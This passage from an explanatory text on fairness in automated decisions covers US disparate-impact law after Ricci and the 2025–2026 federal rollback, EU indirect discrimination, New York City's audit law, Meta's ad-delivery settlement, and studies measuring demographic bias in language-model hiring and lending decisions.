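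In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for those candidates. It held that an employer may take a race-based step to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. A low ratio is not enough, because the employer might still show that the test is job related and that no better alternative exists. The Court noted that this standard is consistent with the ban on adjusting scores.

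Under *Ricci*, employers may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An employer could compare several valid tests in advance and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. It is less clear whether the employer could train a model with a parity constraint and then use it without giving it access to race. Such a model applies one rule to everybody, but the employer would have chosen that rule for its effect on racial balance. As explained earlier, hiding race from the model also increases the accuracy lost to parity and can create arbitrary differences within groups, so the legally safer route may produce worse decisions.

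### US law in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability, although Title VII has not changed. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and aimed to eliminate this kind of liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to *Trump's Executive Order* by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy group that opposes the order.

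In employment, the EEOC told its investigators on 15 September 2025 to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026, when it published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion calls the Uniform Guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers towards decisions based on race.

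The opinion keeps the three steps of the statute but makes each one much harder for the complainant. Background checks, aptitude tests and school requirements would count as job related unless the complainant showed otherwise. An alternative would have to be equally effective, including in cost, and the employer would prevail if its effectiveness were reasonably disputed. The strength test in the running example would easily survive. The Office of Legal Counsel also argues that a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, training a model with a racial parity constraint could be unlawful even if the model never uses race in a decision.

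This reading guides the executive branch, but judges do not have to follow it. In a published reply, summarized in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders argue that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined and neglects how the majority reconciled the two kinds of discrimination. Their objection has merit, because the *Ricci* majority treated disparate impact as a valid part of the statute and expressly left the constitutional question open. But the opinion also draws on more recent Supreme Court decisions, including a 2026 voting rights case, which make it harder to predict how the Court would rule now.

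The four-fifths rule is close to losing its official status at the EEOC. In October 2026, the White House was reviewing the planned rescission of the guidelines that contain the rule, according to the Law360 report *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a projected effective date of January 2027 but notes that such dates often slip. The federal government's personnel office had already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

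Other EEOC changes affect the evidence and advice employers have relied on. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which larger employers list their workers by job category, sex and race. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied the four-fifths rule to hiring software, but the agency later took the document off its website.

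Title VII is still in force. The National Law Review points out that applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under it, and that withdrawing the guidelines leaves employers having to defend their tests without the accepted method of doing so. An employer who stopped calculating selection rates would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

Whether an agency can end disparate-impact liability by changing its own rules depends on whether those rules created it. Title VI of the same act bars discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, but only agency regulations extended it to unintentional effects. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations. When the Department of Justice (2025) deleted disparate impact from its Title VI rules on 10 December 2025, it therefore removed the main way of challenging unintentional effects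 in the programmes it funds. The Department of Transportation followed in June 2026 (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule in April 2026 that drops disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect 90 days after publication. The regulator of national banks had already removed disparate impact from its supervisory guidance, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate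 Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulations, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, so a new regulation cannot abolish them.

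State law also still applies. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules for lenders, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Several states and cities also enforce their own disparate-impact standards in employment. A company that operates nationally may therefore have to explain a large gap in treatment rates even if no federal agency asks about it. Federal agencies can still use such a gap as evidence of intentional discrimination, as the Office of Legal Counsel expressly accepts.

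### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law reaches a similar result by prohibiting indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a UK rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. About 77% of men and 69% of women met the condition. The Court did not find this difference considerable on its face, but added that a smaller gap could indicate discrimination if it persisted over a long period.

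Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examined this case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, first published in 2020. They found that judges decide case by case, often by intuition, which groups to compare, what evidence is relevant and how large a gap is unacceptable. A programmer cannot turn this practice into one fixed formula. Their paper proposed a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for courts. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, among applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect.

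In the running example, B makes up 64% of the people the strong-only policy refuses but 33% of those it accepts. Among applicants of equal strength, the policy treats the two groups identically, so the statistic is closely related to conditional parity. A court would still have to decide whether strength is a legitimate feature, and would also ask whether a less harmful rule could serve the same aim.

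In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that equal error rates suit EU law poorly because errors are measured against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be unequal. They argue that criteria based on treatment rates better suit the law's aim of real equality of opportunity. This is a good reason to examine treatment rates first, but it does not make parity a legal duty, since an employer or lender may still justify a gap.

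EU law also restricts separate treatment by group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference that allowed for exceptions in individual cases. A fixed lower cut-off for women would favour less qualified candidates and allow no exceptions, so it would be hard to defend under either decision.

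### Published impact ratios in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish treatment rates but sets no limit on the gap between them. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The summary must include selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The impact ratio is the same ratio used in the four-fifths rule.

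If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can understate the gap that applicants face. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, predictions range from 0.2 to 1 in A and from 0 to 0.8 in B. The median is 0.5, which 37.5% of B and 62.5% of A exceed, so the published ratio would be 0.6. If the employer interviews only people who score above 0.7, it selects 12.5% of B and 37.5% of A, and the ratio of selection rates is 0.33.

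In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because they may not use such tools or may have concluded that a human makes the real decision. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. An employer whose audit shows a poor ratio also has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool, so the published ratios are probably better than the unpublished ones.

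A duty to publish treatment rates can inform applicants and regulators only if someone checks who has to publish. The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of such a duty in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

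### Evening out who sees housing ads

Meta, Facebook's owner, has equalized an action more directly than most organizations. The Justice Department sued the company in June 2022, alleging that its advertising system broke the Fair Housing Act. Advertisers choose an eligible audience, but Meta's algorithms decide which members see an ad. The department argued that these algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, so some groups saw fewer housing ads. Meta settled the same day and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

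Once enough people have seen a running ad, the system compares their make-up by sex and estimated race or ethnicity with that of the eligible audience. If a group has seen the ad too rarely, the system changes the bids that determine which ads people see, then measures again. Meta does not ask US users for their race, so it estimates race from surnames and places of residence. It also adds random noise to protect privacy.

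The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, the difference between the actual and the eligible audience be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads when compared by sex, and for 81.0% when compared by estimated race or ethnicity. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, verified Meta's figures for the court. Meta also said it would extend the system to US job and credit ads.

An ad can meet a 10-point target for the difference between audiences and still have treatment rates that would fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose 10,000 people are eligible, half of them women, and 2,000 people see the ad. If 40% of the viewers are women, the difference from the eligible audience is 10 points and the ad meets the target. But only 800 of the 5,000 women see it, or 16%, compared with 24% of the men. The ratio of these rates is 0.67, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

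The targets also don't specify how many people should see an ad. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana et al., 2025) tested the system from outside. The experiments suggest that the system narrows differences between groups, but partly by showing ads to fewer people and at greater cost to advertisers. If so, some of the equality comes from levelling down. A target for the number of people reached in each group would discourage this.

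The court's oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta has since been free to change the system or switch it off. The federal government, which demanded the system, now opposes correcting racial imbalances without proof of intent, so another such settlement looks unlikely for now.

### Language models as decision-makers

Researchers have tested whether language models would treat groups differently if companies used them to screen applicants. Most of these tests change a name or a stated attribute and keep the rest of the file the same. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They wrote 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or offer someone a job, and varied the person's age, sex and race. This produced 9,450 prompts for Claude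 2, an early Anthropic model.

The measure was the change in the log-odds of a favourable answer. An increase of 0.5, for example, would raise a 50% chance to about 62%. Without special instructions, the model favoured women and non-white people over otherwise identical white men, and disfavoured people over 60. Telling it that discrimination is illegal, or to ignore demographic information, greatly reduced the differences.

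In a later test, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An and colleagues sent about 361,000 randomized résumés to five models. The models scored women higher, and Black men lower, than white men with similar qualifications. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

Realistic details in a prompt can reveal larger differences. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added company descriptions and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates, and instructions not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this. Removing information about race and sex from the models' internal calculations reduced the differences to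 less than 2.5 points. This suggests that a company should test a model with the prompts it will use, since a short artificial prompt can make the model look fairer than it is.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen et al., first released in 2024) found the opposite bias in lending. The researchers gave several models real mortgage applications with randomly assigned race and credit scores. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate. Simply instructing the models to use no bias nearly removed this difference. Companies have since replaced the models in all these tests, so current models may show effects of a different size or direction.

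Such a test checks whether identical files get identical decisions, as in Bian and colleagues' definition of action fairness. Even a perfect result would not show that a model treats groups at equal rates. The strong-only policy would pass despite a 30-point parity gap, and the most accurate policy with parity would fail because it gives places to weak applicants only if they belong to B.

The two measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose a model selects all strong applicants and also gives weak members of B, but not weak members of A, a 10% chance. When weak applicants have identical files, the model favours B. In the real pool, it selects 37% of B and 60% of A, a ratio of 0.62, which would count as evidence of adverse impact against B under the four-fifths rule. A court could find disparate treatment of A's members and still require the employer to justify the test of strength.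 To find both problems, an auditor has to swap the group attribute on identical files and also calculate selection rates among actual applicants.
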